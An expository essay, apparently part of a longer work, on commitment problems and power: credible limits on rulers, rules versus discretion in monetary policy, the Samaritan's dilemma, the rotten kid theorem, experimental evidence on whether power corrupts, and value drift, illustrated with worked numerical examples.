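| Chance of honesty, according to the farmer | Law? | Honest ruler gets | Dishonest ruler gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Yes | 15 | 15 |
| 80% | No | 15 | 30 |
| 80% | Yes | 15 | 15 |

At 50 per cent, an honest ruler gains 15 by losing a power he would never have used, and the farmer gains 5. The power hurts the ruler because the farmer decides whether to plant before the ruler decides how much to take, and if the farmer doesn't plant, there is no harvest to take half of. The inclusion argument, that the power should not hurt a ruler because one who can take everything can also take half, therefore fails here.

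A dishonest ruler would also accept the law at 50 per cent, so accepting it does not prove that a ruler is honest. The law still works because the farmer no longer needs proof. Posner and Vermeule describe a similar problem for presidents in *The Credible Executive* (2007). A badly motivated president can say the same things as a public-spirited one, so voters withhold discretion they would like to give a good president.

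The honest ruler could instead promise the farmer a lower tax, but a dishonest ruler could promise the same. To win the farmer over, the honest ruler would have to leave him at least 10/q. When q is 50 per cent, that is 20, and the ruler would keep 10 instead of the 15 he gets under the law. When q is 1/3, he would have to leave the farmer the whole harvest, and below that even the whole harvest would not be enough.

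An imperfect law can still persuade a farmer to plant. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the ruler is honest. If the law would stop a dishonest ruler one time in three, the farmer can expect to keep his half with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 2/3. He will plant if the probability is any higher than that.

### English kings and their creditors

Lenders to a king are in the farmer's position, because they must hand over the money before they know whether he will repay it. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. After a year he paid the interest but kept the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, solved this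 problem by limiting the Crown.

After the revolution, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and many of the country's wealth holders had representatives there. He could no longer dismiss judges at will. For each long-term loan, Parliament began to set aside a new tax to cover the interest. Two kings had been removed within a lifetime, so later kings knew they might be removed too if they broke the agreement. North and Weingast think a king's wish for a good reputation would not have been enough by itself to make him repay. Kings most needed money during wars, when a king who might lose his throne cared less about being able to borrow in ten years' time.

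Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40 per cent of national income. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Greater demand for loans alone should have raised the rate, so lenders seem to have come to trust the government more. North and Weingast add that England could not have defeated France without this money.

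Several historians doubt that 1688 made so much difference. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, divides them into two groups. Nathan Sussman, Yishay Yafeh, Gregory Clark and others find no sharp change in interest rates or the protection of property at the revolution. Patrick O'Brien, Stephan Epstein and others think the important changes were technical, such as better taxation, and had accumulated over the previous decades. The interest rates give the first group some support. Before the revolution the Crown had paid between 6 and 30 per cent on small, short loans, so 14 per cent afterwards was not obviously an improvement. Woodruff (2010) also reports David Stasavage's objection that a constitution that forbids a ruler to repudiate his debts does not ensure that he can raise the taxes to pay them.

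Cox defends the revolution as a turning point but thinks the main limit on the crown concerned taxes. Parliament had feared that the king would spend tax money in ways it disliked. James II received most of his revenue for life, and Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to end only about 7 per cent of his income. For William and Mary the figure was 69 per cent, because Parliament granted the customs duties for periods of only six months to five years. Annual tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685, had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

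The war with France gave Parliament its own reason to vote for taxes, so the new limits on the king don't explain the whole increase. North and Weingast also concede that England's older property rights and common law might eventually have forced its kings to behave responsibly anyway. The evidence is strong that William could raise far more money than earlier kings, who had fewer limits on their power, but it is less certain how much of the difference came from those limits.

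### Promises to supporters

Rulers also have trouble making credible promises to the people who fight for them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a ruler who relies on captains to defeat a series of challengers. He pays them after each victory, when he needs them less.

In an example with invented numbers, an island yields its ruler 100 a year. A challenger with 10 captains arrives once every five years on average, and a ruler with n captains beats him with probability n/(n + 10). Each battle costs a captain 5, so captains will fight only if the ruler promises to pay them enough. The ruler discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. His position is then worth his yearly income after paying the captains, divided by 0.05 + 0.2 × his chance of losing a battle.

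| Captains | Yearly pay each one needs | Chance of winning a battle | Value of the ruler's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.50 | 50% | 500 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 67% | 536 |

The ruler would be better off with 20 captains. He would win more often, and each captain would accept lower pay because they would be more likely to receive it. But if the captains never talk to one another, the ruler could secretly stop paying six of them after a victory, which would raise the value of his position to 553. The captains foresee this, so they don't believe he will keep all 20. With these numbers, he can credibly promise to keep at most 10.

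A court in which the captains regularly meet solves the problem. If the ruler cheats one of them, the others find out and desert him. He could then keep the whole 100 a year, but only until the next challenger arrived, so his position would be worth 400. He therefore prefers to pay all 20. Myerson proves more generally that an absolute ruler would always gain from being able to commit to more supporters than he can credibly keep, and concludes that such a ruler would prefer to give up his absolute power.

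In this model, it is enough for the captains to talk to one another. But *Accessing the state*, a study of dictatorships, argues that institutions restrain a leader only when they shift power away from him, for instance by giving elites government posts whose money and prestige they could use to challenge him. Either way, the promise protects the ruler's supporters. It helps farmers only if the ruler whom the captains keep in power treats farmers well.

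### Why a trusted government may still need rules

The honest ruler had a problem because the farmer doubted his aims. A government can have a similar problem even when everyone knows its aims are good. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where it would be best if nobody lived. But if people do live there, it is best to protect them with dams. People know this, so they build houses on the plain and the government builds the dams.

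Suppose a house on a floodplain is worth 3 more to its owner than a house elsewhere. A flood would do 20 in damage to it, and protecting it costs the public 8. Once the house is there, a government that cares about people will spend 8 to save 20. The owner gains 3 and the public loses 8, for a net loss of 5. If the government could not build dams, the owner would live elsewhere. A law against building on the floodplain has the same effect without leaving anyone in danger.

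The Nobel committee's account of Kydland and Prescott's work (Nobel Prize, 2004) calls this a time consistency problem, in which the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best once people have acted on it. Patents are another example. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would gain if every company could copy it, but if the government always allowed this, companies would have less reason to invent drugs.

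Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour turns out to be cheap and firms hire more people. A government that cares about unemployment is therefore tempted to cause a little more inflation than people expect. Robert Barro and David Gordon later expressed the problem with a simple cost, which a benevolent government tries to minimise:

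(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of unexpected inflation. With a = 1 and b = 2, an extra point of inflation adds π to the harm and 2 to the benefit, so the government raises inflation until π is 2. The table gives the net harm in each case.

| | People expect 0 | People expect 2 |
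|---|---|---|
| Inflation is 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Inflation is 2 | −2 | 2 |

The government does better by choosing inflation of 2, whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect 2. Because nobody is surprised, unemployment is no lower than it would be with stable prices, and the loss is 2. If a binding rule kept inflation at 0, people would expect 0 and the loss would be 0.

A government can do better under a rule than with discretion because the rule changes what people expect. Before 1977, as Fischer (1988) explains, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a government with discretion could always adopt the policy the rule would have required. This is the inclusion argument again, and it leaves out the rule's effect on expectations. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers in their argument are neither stupid nor evil. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion"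 After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on conflicts of interest between citizens.

Kydland and Prescott assume that people forecast policy without systematic errors, and they acknowledge that economists still disagreed about this. If people expected 0 whatever the government did, discretion would give a loss of −2 and would be better than the rule. However, their argument requires only that people have some idea of how the government will react.

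They also simulated a government that kept changing an investment tax credit while firms kept adjusting to its policy. In one simulation, the first two rounds improved the economy, but the process ended with a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the changes made the economy fluctuate more and more.

A fixed rule cannot respond to events. For example, Milton Friedman proposed that the money supply should grow at a constant rate. As the blog Uneasy Money notes, people would then usually have more or less cash than they wanted, because their demand for it changes.

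Suppose the best rate of inflation now varies around 0 by a random amount s, which the government sees only after people have agreed on wages. The harm is then (a/2)(π − s)². With discretion, the government chooses s + 2, and the average harm is still 2. Under a rule that fixes inflation at 0, the average harm is half the average of s².

| Size of the typical shock | Average cost of the rule | Average cost of discretion |
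|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 |

The rule is better as long as the typical shock is smaller than b/a, which is also the amount of pointless inflation that discretion produces. A government should therefore bind itself if its temptation to inflate is strong and the economy is calm, but not if the temptation is weak and the economy is turbulent.

The government could also put someone with different aims in charge. A central banker who cared only about the harm from inflation would choose s every time, and people would expect 0 on average. The average loss would be 0, even by the government's own formula, which counts unemployment. Schelling describes a similar tactic in bargaining, where someone hands a decision to a representative whose incentives differ from his own.

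### The Samaritan's dilemma

The farmer leaves his field unplanted because a ruler may take his harvest, but other people may stop working because they know someone will help them. In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), Buchanan distinguishes an active and a passive form of this problem. In the active form, the Samaritan (someone who can help) and the recipient each rank the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each pair of ranks lists the Samaritan's first.

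| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whether or not the recipient works. The recipient knows this and would rather receive help without working, so he does not work. If the Samaritan could not help, the recipient would work.

If she gave up the power to help entirely, both of them would get 2, which is worse for each than the current outcome. She needs a narrower limit that lets her help only people who work. The recipient then gets 3 if he works and 1 if he doesn't, so he works, and she gets 4.

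In the passive form, the Samaritan would rather not help someone who is already working. Suppose she ranks work without help at 4, work with help at 3, help without work at 2 and neither at 1, while the recipient's ranks stay the same. If he can convince her that he won't work whether or not she helps, she helps him and gets 2. If she loses all power to help, he works and she gets 4, her best possible outcome.

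In both forms, the limit makes the recipient worse off by his own ranking, from 4 to 3 in the active form and from 4 to 2 in the passive form. An altruist who only wanted him to have what he prefers would help him and have no dilemma. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion from a formal version of the game, finding that altruism alone does not produce the dilemma and that the Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing in return. Buchanan made no assumption about the Samaritan's motives.

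An altruist can have other reasons for setting conditions. Money that goes to someone who could support himself is not available to someone who can't. If the minister covers every hospital's deficit, a director who saves money only leaves more for hospitals that overspend. Schelling mentions Arthur Smithies's term for one way to exploit this, "coercive deficiency", which means using up a year's budget so early that the need for more becomes irresistible. A director who does this will get more money from a minister who has to keep the wards open.

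The Samaritan may find it very hard to refuse help when someone needs it. ProMarket describes the dilemma as partly about "strategic courage", the willingness to accept a painful refusal now for better behaviour later. According to *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025), Buchanan recommended an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that keep people from being personally involved in welfare decisions. An official who applies a published rule by post does not have to refuse anyone face to face. But the rule may also exclude people who could not have worked, and the official will not see them either.

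### The rotten kid theorem

An altruist's power to give can also make selfish people behave well. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1974 that if a caring head of a family gives money to all the other members, even the most selfish of them will want the family's total income to be as high as possible (explained in Bergstrom 2005, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*).

Suppose a mother has 120, her son has 20 and her daughter has 40, and the mother gives away enough to leave all three with the same amount. Each then has 60. The son could gain 10 by doing something that costs his sister 40. If the mother had no money, he would do it. But because she evens out what they have, it would reduce the family's total from 180 to 150 and everyone's share from 60 to 50, so he doesn't do it.

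The son behaves because his mother can still change her gifts after seeing what he has done. She doesn't have to threaten him or commit herself in advance, and committing herself could do harm. If she had irrevocably promised 40 to her son and 20 to her daughter, he would have 60 if he behaved and 70 if he cheated his sister.

More money makes her influence stronger. If she had only 30, she would give her son 5 when he behaved, which would leave each of them with 25. If he cheated his sister, he would have 30, and his mother could not take any of it back, because her gifts to him cannot fall below zero. The theorem therefore gives an altruist a reason to want more power apart from what the extra money buys, because people who expect something from her have a stake in everyone she cares about.

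However, *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) shows that the theorem can fail unless well-being is transferable, which roughly means that money can move well-being from one person to another at the same rate whatever they are doing. For example, suppose the son can earn 30 by working, and dislikes the work as much as losing 15, however rich he is. If he works, the family gains 15 overall. A mother who wants all three family members to be equally well off can pay him 15 for his trouble and divide the rest equally, so he chooses to work because he, like the others, ends up 5 better off.

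Now suppose that the son enjoys money less when he has less time to spend it. Suppose also that each child's well-being is the square root of the product of their money and free time, and that the mother divides the children's money to maximize their total well-being. If neither child works, they have 60 between them, and each gets 30. If the son gives up half his free time to earn another 60, the mother divides 120, giving 80 to his sister, who has more time to enjoy it, and 40 to him. He would rather have 30 and all his free time, so he does not work, even though working would have raised the children's total well-being by more than a fifth.

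The mother now has the Samaritan's problem. Her son foresees that if he works, she will give most of the proceeds to his sister. If she could commit to dividing the first 60 equally and letting him keep half of what he earns, he would have 60 and half his free time. That would leave him as well off as if he had not worked, so a slightly larger share would persuade him to work.

### When a limit is worth the flexibility it costs

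In all these cases, other people act first, based on what they expect the agent to want when her turn comes. The mother in the first family example can keep her discretion, because her later wishes reward her son for behaving well. The ruler, the flood-plain government and the Samaritan would each gain from a limit on their options, because what people expect them to do encourages worse behaviour. A good agent therefore has to consider how people will act when they can predict her decisions, including her kind ones.

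A limit is less useful when people already trust the agent. Suppose an invasion threatens the farmer's country one year in ten, and an honest ruler could prevent 100 of damage by giving the whole harvest to the army. If the farmer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the ruler is honest, he expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 15 = 10.8 from planting, so he plants without any law. A law that always protected half the harvest would then add an average of 10 a year in damage and bring no benefit. If the farmer puts the chance at 50 per cent, he will not plant without the law, so even an honest ruler would have no harvest to give to the army.

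A limit can allow for emergencies by giving someone else a say in the decision. After 1688, the English Crown could change the terms of a loan only with Parliament's agreement, so the government could still act in a crisis but the king could not act alone. Kydland and Prescott suggest that a legislature could set economic rules that take effect only after two years, and that changing them should be slow and difficult except in emergencies. They also prefer simple rules, because people can easily see when a policymaker breaks one. If only the agent can verify an emergency, the limit no longer protects anyone from a dishonest ruler, who could claim an emergency whenever he wanted to escape it.

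The people who enforce a limit may also use their new strength to remove the agent. In *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (2008), Myerson studies rulers who can attract investment by allowing more political freedom. The investment brings in revenue, but the freedom makes the ruler more likely to lose power. A selfish ruler may therefore refuse a limit that would make his country richer.

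An altruist should be more willing to accept a limit on her power that could lose her the post, because she also counts what her successor achieves. Suppose an independent board would stop a health minister from seizing hospitals' savings. Hospitals would then invest more, and the ministry would produce 110 units instead of 100. But there would be a 10 per cent chance that the board's criticism would lose her the post to a candidate who would produce 40. With the board, patients can expect 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 40 = 103 units, which is more than 100, so she should support it. A minister who counted only her own results would expect 0.9 × 110 = 99 and oppose it.

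## Whether power changes the aims of those who hold it

The hospital director expects to produce 100 units a year at the ministry because she wants people to be healthier, but after some years as minister she may want something else. Many powerful people behave badly. This may be because power tends to corrupt, as Lord Acton said, or because people who were already bad tried harder than others to get power.

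Cotra points out in *Does power corrupt?* that the two explanations have nearly opposite implications for a good person, who should avoid power if it corrupts, but should try to get some if corrupt people tend to gain it, to make up for them. She suspects that the second pattern is more robust. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who she thinks was as reckless before he had his billions as after he lost them. She also thinks that many people who sought power to improve the world turned out fine, although she knows of few clear cases. Those cases are a poor sample, because people who set out to do good and went wrong may now be famous only for what they did wrong.

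The advice to avoid power is also weaker than it looks, because somebody else will usually hold that power instead. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that office changes the director so much that the ministry ends up yielding −20. The ministry's expected value under her is then 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 20 = 70, and the total falls from 108 to 78, still well above the 50 if she refuses. If office is equally dangerous for the other candidate, and his 40 doesn't already allow for that, the ministry's expected value under him is only 25. Refusing then yields a total of 35, which is 43 less than accepting.

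If his 40 already includes the danger, she should refuse once her own chance of going bad is above 58/120, or about 48 per cent. If she used 30 of her 100 units to stay in office, that limit would fall to 28/90, or 31 per cent. So she needs at least a rough idea of how likely power is to change her.

### Giving people power at random

It is hard to separate the two explanations by studying real leaders, because people who hold office differ from people who don't in many other ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise a worker in a simulated job. Half could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, and the other half could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the powerful half relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence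 workers, or 16 per cent.

That result is not much evidence of corruption, because a supervisor who offers a raise has done nothing wrong. It is more worrying that the students with power rated their workers lower and were less inclined to believe the workers had any motivation of their own. Only 35 per cent of the students with power wanted to meet the worker for a coffee, compared with 79 per cent of the others. But each group had 14 students, so the difference is between 5 people and 11, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

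MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment and asked nine specialists, none of whom knew of one. He ran a pilot with seven participants and concluded that they hardly used their powers. But he counted only threats, and everyone who had the power to raise pay offered a raise. The pilot's results therefore differ less from Kipnis's than MacLellan's summary suggests, though seven people are too few to show whether Kipnis's findings replicate.

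Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's perspective. They made participants feel powerful or powerless, then asked them to draw an E on their own foreheads. According to MacLellan, those who felt powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. By contrast, in a 2001 experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park, participants who played professors remembered more of an email exchange than those who played students. Neither task measures aims, and a minister who forgets how a hospital looks to a patient may still want the patient to recover.

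Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, object that many such experiments only ask people to imagine or remember having power, and that little depends on what participants do. They therefore gave leaders real control over money. They randomly picked 162 leaders from 478 students at a Swiss business school. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders could also take 150 more, with a loss of 180 to followers. Some had three followers, who split the losses between them. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader took one of the harmful options.

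| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The experimenters picked the leaders at random, so selection can't explain these differences. But the leaders' aims need not have changed either, because people with the same aims can behave worse when their options include a bigger temptation. A leader who dislikes cheating as much as losing 100 points will cheat for an extra 150 points but not for an extra 50. Someone who would not take 60 points from one person may be willing to take 20 from each of three.

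Bendahan and colleagues assume in their model that power changes the leader. Each point he takes beyond what others consider fair brings him a benefit l and guilt c(p), which falls as his power p grows. He breaks the fairness norm when l is greater than c(p). If a point is worth 1 to him and the guilt is 1.2, he keeps to the norm, but if more power lowers the guilt to 0.8, he takes as much as he can. The results in the table are consistent with this model, but also with leaders' aims staying fixed.

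Their next experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions each to see how people changed as their power grew. After five decisions, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten they also received a more harmful option. Beforehand, the experimenters had asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do and had announced the answers. Only 3 per cent had endorsed the harmful choice. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both more power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better than the rest at first, but power still affected them. That should worry anyone who relies on good character, though the evidence comes from a single session with students, and here too the temptation grew along with the power.

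### Who gets worse

In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the best-known demonstration of the harm power can do, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to act as guards or prisoners. He had to stop after six days because the guards were mistreating the prisoners. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* objects that a few young men cannot represent all human personalities, and that power does not corrupt everyone equally.

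Other experiments have looked at which people power corrupts most. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues studied moral identity, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's view of herself. According to Bendahan and colleagues, the study found that people with a weak moral identity were more prone to act selfishly when they had power. In an earlier experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues, participants divided work between themselves and someone who was absent. Those who tend to think about what they get in return left more work for the absent person, while those who tend to think about other people's needs took on more themselves.

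These results suggest that power lets people act on the character they already have. *Out of Control!?*, a 2015 paper on self-control and generosity, calls this amplification and contrasts it with the older view that power makes people selfish. If the amplification view is right, power is less risky for a good person than for a selfish one. The honest leaders in the Swiss experiment are evidence against this view.

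*Cheating at the Top* (2021) reports that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. Dominant people are more likely to acquire power, so this finding supports the view that corrupt people gain power. Researchers who compared powerful and powerless people without accounting for personality would attribute to power some dishonesty that existed before people gained it.

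The effect of power on behaviour also varies between experiments that test the same thing. *When those who know do share* (2019) reports several experiments on whether powerful people keep useful information to themselves. The table gives the average number of important private facts that participants shared when their only goal was to do the task.

| | Low power | High power | Size of the effect (r) |
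|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (127 people) | 1.71 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Second experiment (123 people) | 1.62 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| Third experiment (185 people) | 1.71 | 1.37 | 0.09 |

The effect shrank each time, and in the second experiment it was small enough to be due to chance. In the third experiment, when participants had a goal for the whole group, the powerful and the powerless both shared 2.06 facts on average.

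Reviewers of this research have become cautious. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, wrote that power usually gives people a sense of entitlement but does not always have bad consequences. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the idea that power corrupts an oversimplification, because power can make people behave worse or better. On this evidence, the director's chance of going bad is above zero, but no experiment can establish whether it is 5 per cent or 25 per cent.

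### From a day of power to years in office

In an article for the World Economic Forum, *Why being in charge could be making you worse at your job* (2018), Foulk describes an experiment in real workplaces that made people feel powerful on some working days and not on others. On the days they felt powerful, they reported behaving more abusively towards their co-workers and felt that others had treated them more rudely. Because the experiment compares people with themselves, differences in personality can't explain the result. But it changed only how powerful the participants felt, and only for a day, and they judged their own behaviour.

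Years in office could change a minister in ways that an hour in a laboratory cannot. In *The Lord of the Rings*, several wise characters refuse a ring that would give them enormous power because they fear what it would do to them. Outside fiction, the loss of ordinary social pressure could explain such a change. Most people have about as much power as those around them, and they depend on one another. Someone who is rude loses friends, and someone who cheats may lose her job. This pressure affects how people behave and, over time, what they want. A very powerful person can dismiss anyone who objects, and the people who remain have reasons to agree with her.

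Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each year in office moves a minister's priorities 4 points from where they started, on a 100-point scale, and that colleagues who are free to object pull them back by a fifth of the distance each year. The gap levels off at 20 points, where the pull is also 4. If flattery weakens the pull to a twentieth, the gap levels off at 80.

Power could change an organisation's aims as well as a person's. A powerful organisation also attracts people who want power, so its aims may get worse even if nobody in it changes.

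Cotra mentions other ways power could lead someone astray. People who want favours may stop telling a powerful person the truth. The powerful person may get used to a way of life they can't give up, or do harm on the way to power that they never make up for. Doing harm may also change their beliefs. In a 2012 experiment quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval found that people adjust their moral principles to their actions as much as their actions to their principles. A minister who breaks a promise to win office may come to think that such promises don't matter much.

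Bad behaviour by long-serving leaders doesn't prove that power has changed their aims. In the newer model that Bueno de Mesquita described, rulers spend less on public goods the longer they stay, because they are in less danger of losing power. A ruler who was selfish from the start would do the same. A minister who worries that power will change her can work with colleagues she can't dismiss and regularly ask them what she has got wrong.

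### If bad candidates are more likely to win

Suppose that 10 per cent of the candidates for powerful posts are secretly bad, and that a bad candidate is five times as likely to succeed as a good one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are bad and 900 are good. If half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones succeed, there are 50 bad winners and 90 good ones, so 36 per cent of the winners are bad. In general, if a share b of candidates are bad and they are r times as likely to succeed, the share of winners who are bad is

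br/(br + 1 − b)

| How many times as likely bad candidates are to succeed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of winners who are bad | 10% | 18% | 36% | 50% |

One reader of Cotra's essay applies this reasoning to a single person. People don't know themselves perfectly, so someone might put the chance that she would use power for evil at 10 per cent. But if bad people are much more likely to get power, the chance may be 30 to 50 per cent given that she gets it. The reader concludes that such a person should avoid seeking power.

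The probabilities are right, but the conclusion also depends on how much good or harm the director would do. If she is good, accepting the ministry adds 58 units. If she is bad and the ministry yields −20 under her, the total with the hospital's 8 is −12, 62 less than if she had refused. With a 30 per cent chance that she is bad, accepting adds 0.7 × 58 − 0.3 × 62 = 22 units on average. At 36 per cent it adds about 15, and at 50 per cent it loses 2. She should therefore refuse the ministry only if the chance that she is bad is at the very top of the reader's range.

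She should be as suspicious of her rival as she is of herself. Suppose a good rival would produce 40 units at the ministry and a bad one −20, and that she and her rival each have a 36 per cent chance of being bad. The expected total is then about 65 if she takes the post and 29 if he does. Her doubts about herself are a reason to step aside only if she doubts him less, or if nobody else would get the power.

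Her belief that she is good is some evidence that she is, but bad people often believe it too. Suppose that every good candidate and half of the bad ones believe they are good. Among the 140 winners in the example, 90 good ones and 25 bad ones then hold this belief, so a winner who holds it has a 22 per cent chance of being bad, compared with 36 per cent for all winners. If all the bad candidates believe they are good, the chance stays at 36 per cent.

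She may learn more from how she won. If bad candidates succeed because they are willing to lie, and she won without lying, she has less reason to distrust herself. The prime minister offered the director the ministry, so she did not campaign for it. The fivefold advantage of bad candidates may not apply to her if he chose her because her hospital was well run, but she has more to worry about if he chose her because she never contradicts him.

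### Promising to do good later

Someone who expects to stay good may want to gather power now and use it later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a test for such plans in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025). The title refers to how hard it is to misuse a style of reasoning to justify what one has already decided to do. He compares it to the requirement that a scientific theory be falsifiable: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". Asking for power in order to do good later does badly on this test, because a saint and a tyrant can both make the request and both will spend the next ten years raising money, winning allies and defeating rivals.

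An argument that is easy to abuse may still be correct. The director's case for taking the ministry is also a case for more power, but it would require her to refuse if the ministry produced only 41 units under her. A plan to do good later can justify anything only if it doesn't specify how much good, by what means and by when. If she promises to open forty new clinics within three years or resign, a tyrant can make the same promise, but after three years people will see whether he has kept it.

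Buterin also recommends holding firm moral principles that clever reasoning cannot override, and avoiding incentives that would distort one's reasoning. For example, he advises people who want to make AI safer not to work for a company that is speeding up the most advanced fully autonomous AI. This rule will sometimes keep a person from a job in which she really would have done good. It is still worthwhile for someone who would otherwise find an excuse to take any job she wanted.

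The case for waiting also depends on value drift. An altruist who invests money to give away later faces the same calculation as an official who saves up her influence, except that each year the altruist risks losing her aims instead of her job. *The case for investing to give later* (2020), a post by a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cites three sources that together suggest a drift of about 10 per cent a year. The post assumes that an ordinary investor earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. On these figures, a year's delay multiplies the expected gift by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so the altruist should give the money away now.

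However, the 10 per cent figure is for individuals in the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The researcher's own best guess for a strongly committed investor is 2 per cent, which gives a multiplier of 1.029, so the investor should wait. After allowing for other factors, such as the chance to learn about better charities, the researcher estimates the gain from waiting one year at only about 1 per cent. The researcher warned readers not to trust these estimates much.

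The evidence behind the 10 per cent is thin. It apparently includes *Empirical data on value drift* (Savoie 2018), which looks back at 38 people Savoie had met in his first year in the movement. Of the 16 who had been giving about half of their income or making a similar effort, 9 were still doing so five years later. Of the 22 who had been giving about a tenth, 8 still were. Across both groups, this is a loss of about 15 per cent a year. But *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd 2020) reports that most of those who left the more generous group still gave about a tenth, and that only about 2 of the 16 had stopped altogether.

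Todd reviewed six sets of estimates and put the rate of leaving at about 10 per cent over five years for the most committed and socially connected members, or roughly 2 per cent a year. He expects the rate to fall the longer someone stays. In his hypothetical example, 10 per cent leave in the first five years, 7 per cent of the rest in the next five and 15 per cent of those who remain over the following twenty. The table shows how much the result changes with the rate chosen when money grows by 5 per cent a year for 30 years.

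| | Chance of still being altruistic | Expected gift for each 1 invested |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of 10% a year | 4% | 0.18 |
| Drift of 2% a year | 55% | 2.36 |
| Todd's falling rates | 71% | 3.07 |

None of these rates measures what power does to people. Many of Savoie's acquaintances had changed jobs, moved to another city, married or had children. Todd counted people who left the movement or became less involved, and someone can do either without changing their aims. A mother who commented on Savoie's post complained that after she had a baby, other members assumed she no longer cared about having an impact. *Value drift*, an online encyclopedia entry, points out that aims can also change for the better. Both men wrote before FTX collapsed in 2022, so their figures don't show how many people leave after a scandal.

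The data offer some support for the idea that other people help keep a person's aims steady. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 members, and those who had drifted often attributed this to losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout. Todd followed up the 69 people on the list for a 2014 retreat. Six years later, only 1 of the 24 speakers had dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the others. The speakers had closer ties to the movement, but they may also have been more dedicated from the start.

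The guess of 2 per cent for a committed investor assumes that she makes it impossible to take her money back if she becomes selfish. She can do this by putting it into a donor-advised fund, an account from which money can go only to charities, and she can appoint trustees to help decide which ones. A minister can't commit all her influence in this way. She can pass a law that protects hospital budgets from later ministers, including herself, but she keeps her power to appoint officials, reward allies and punish critics, and in ten years she will use it for whatever she wants then.

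## How power enlarges the effects of mistakes

Even if the director's aims never change, her mistakes matter more once she is minister. A useless screening programme at her hospital would have wasted one hospital's money, but the same mistake at the ministry wastes money across the whole country.

Suppose a minister's policy does 100 units of good if she has judged correctly and 300 units of harm if she has not. If she is right with probability r, the policy does 100r − 300(1 − r) units of good on average, which is positive only if r is above 3/4. Doubling her power doubles both the good and the harm, so the threshold stays at 3/4. More power therefore increases the average net good done by a minister who is right 80 per cent of the time and the average net harm done by one who is right 70 per cent of the time.

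The less reliable minister could avoid the harm by leaving the policy alone, if she knew how often she was wrong. The inclusion argument can therefore hold even when an agent has poor judgment, as long as she does not overestimate how reliable her judgment is.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the minister compares ten programmes, none of which does any good. Her analysts estimate the value of each one, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But she picks the programme with the highest estimate, which is 1.54 on average, so she expects a benefit that the programme won't deliver. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

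| Number of worthless options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
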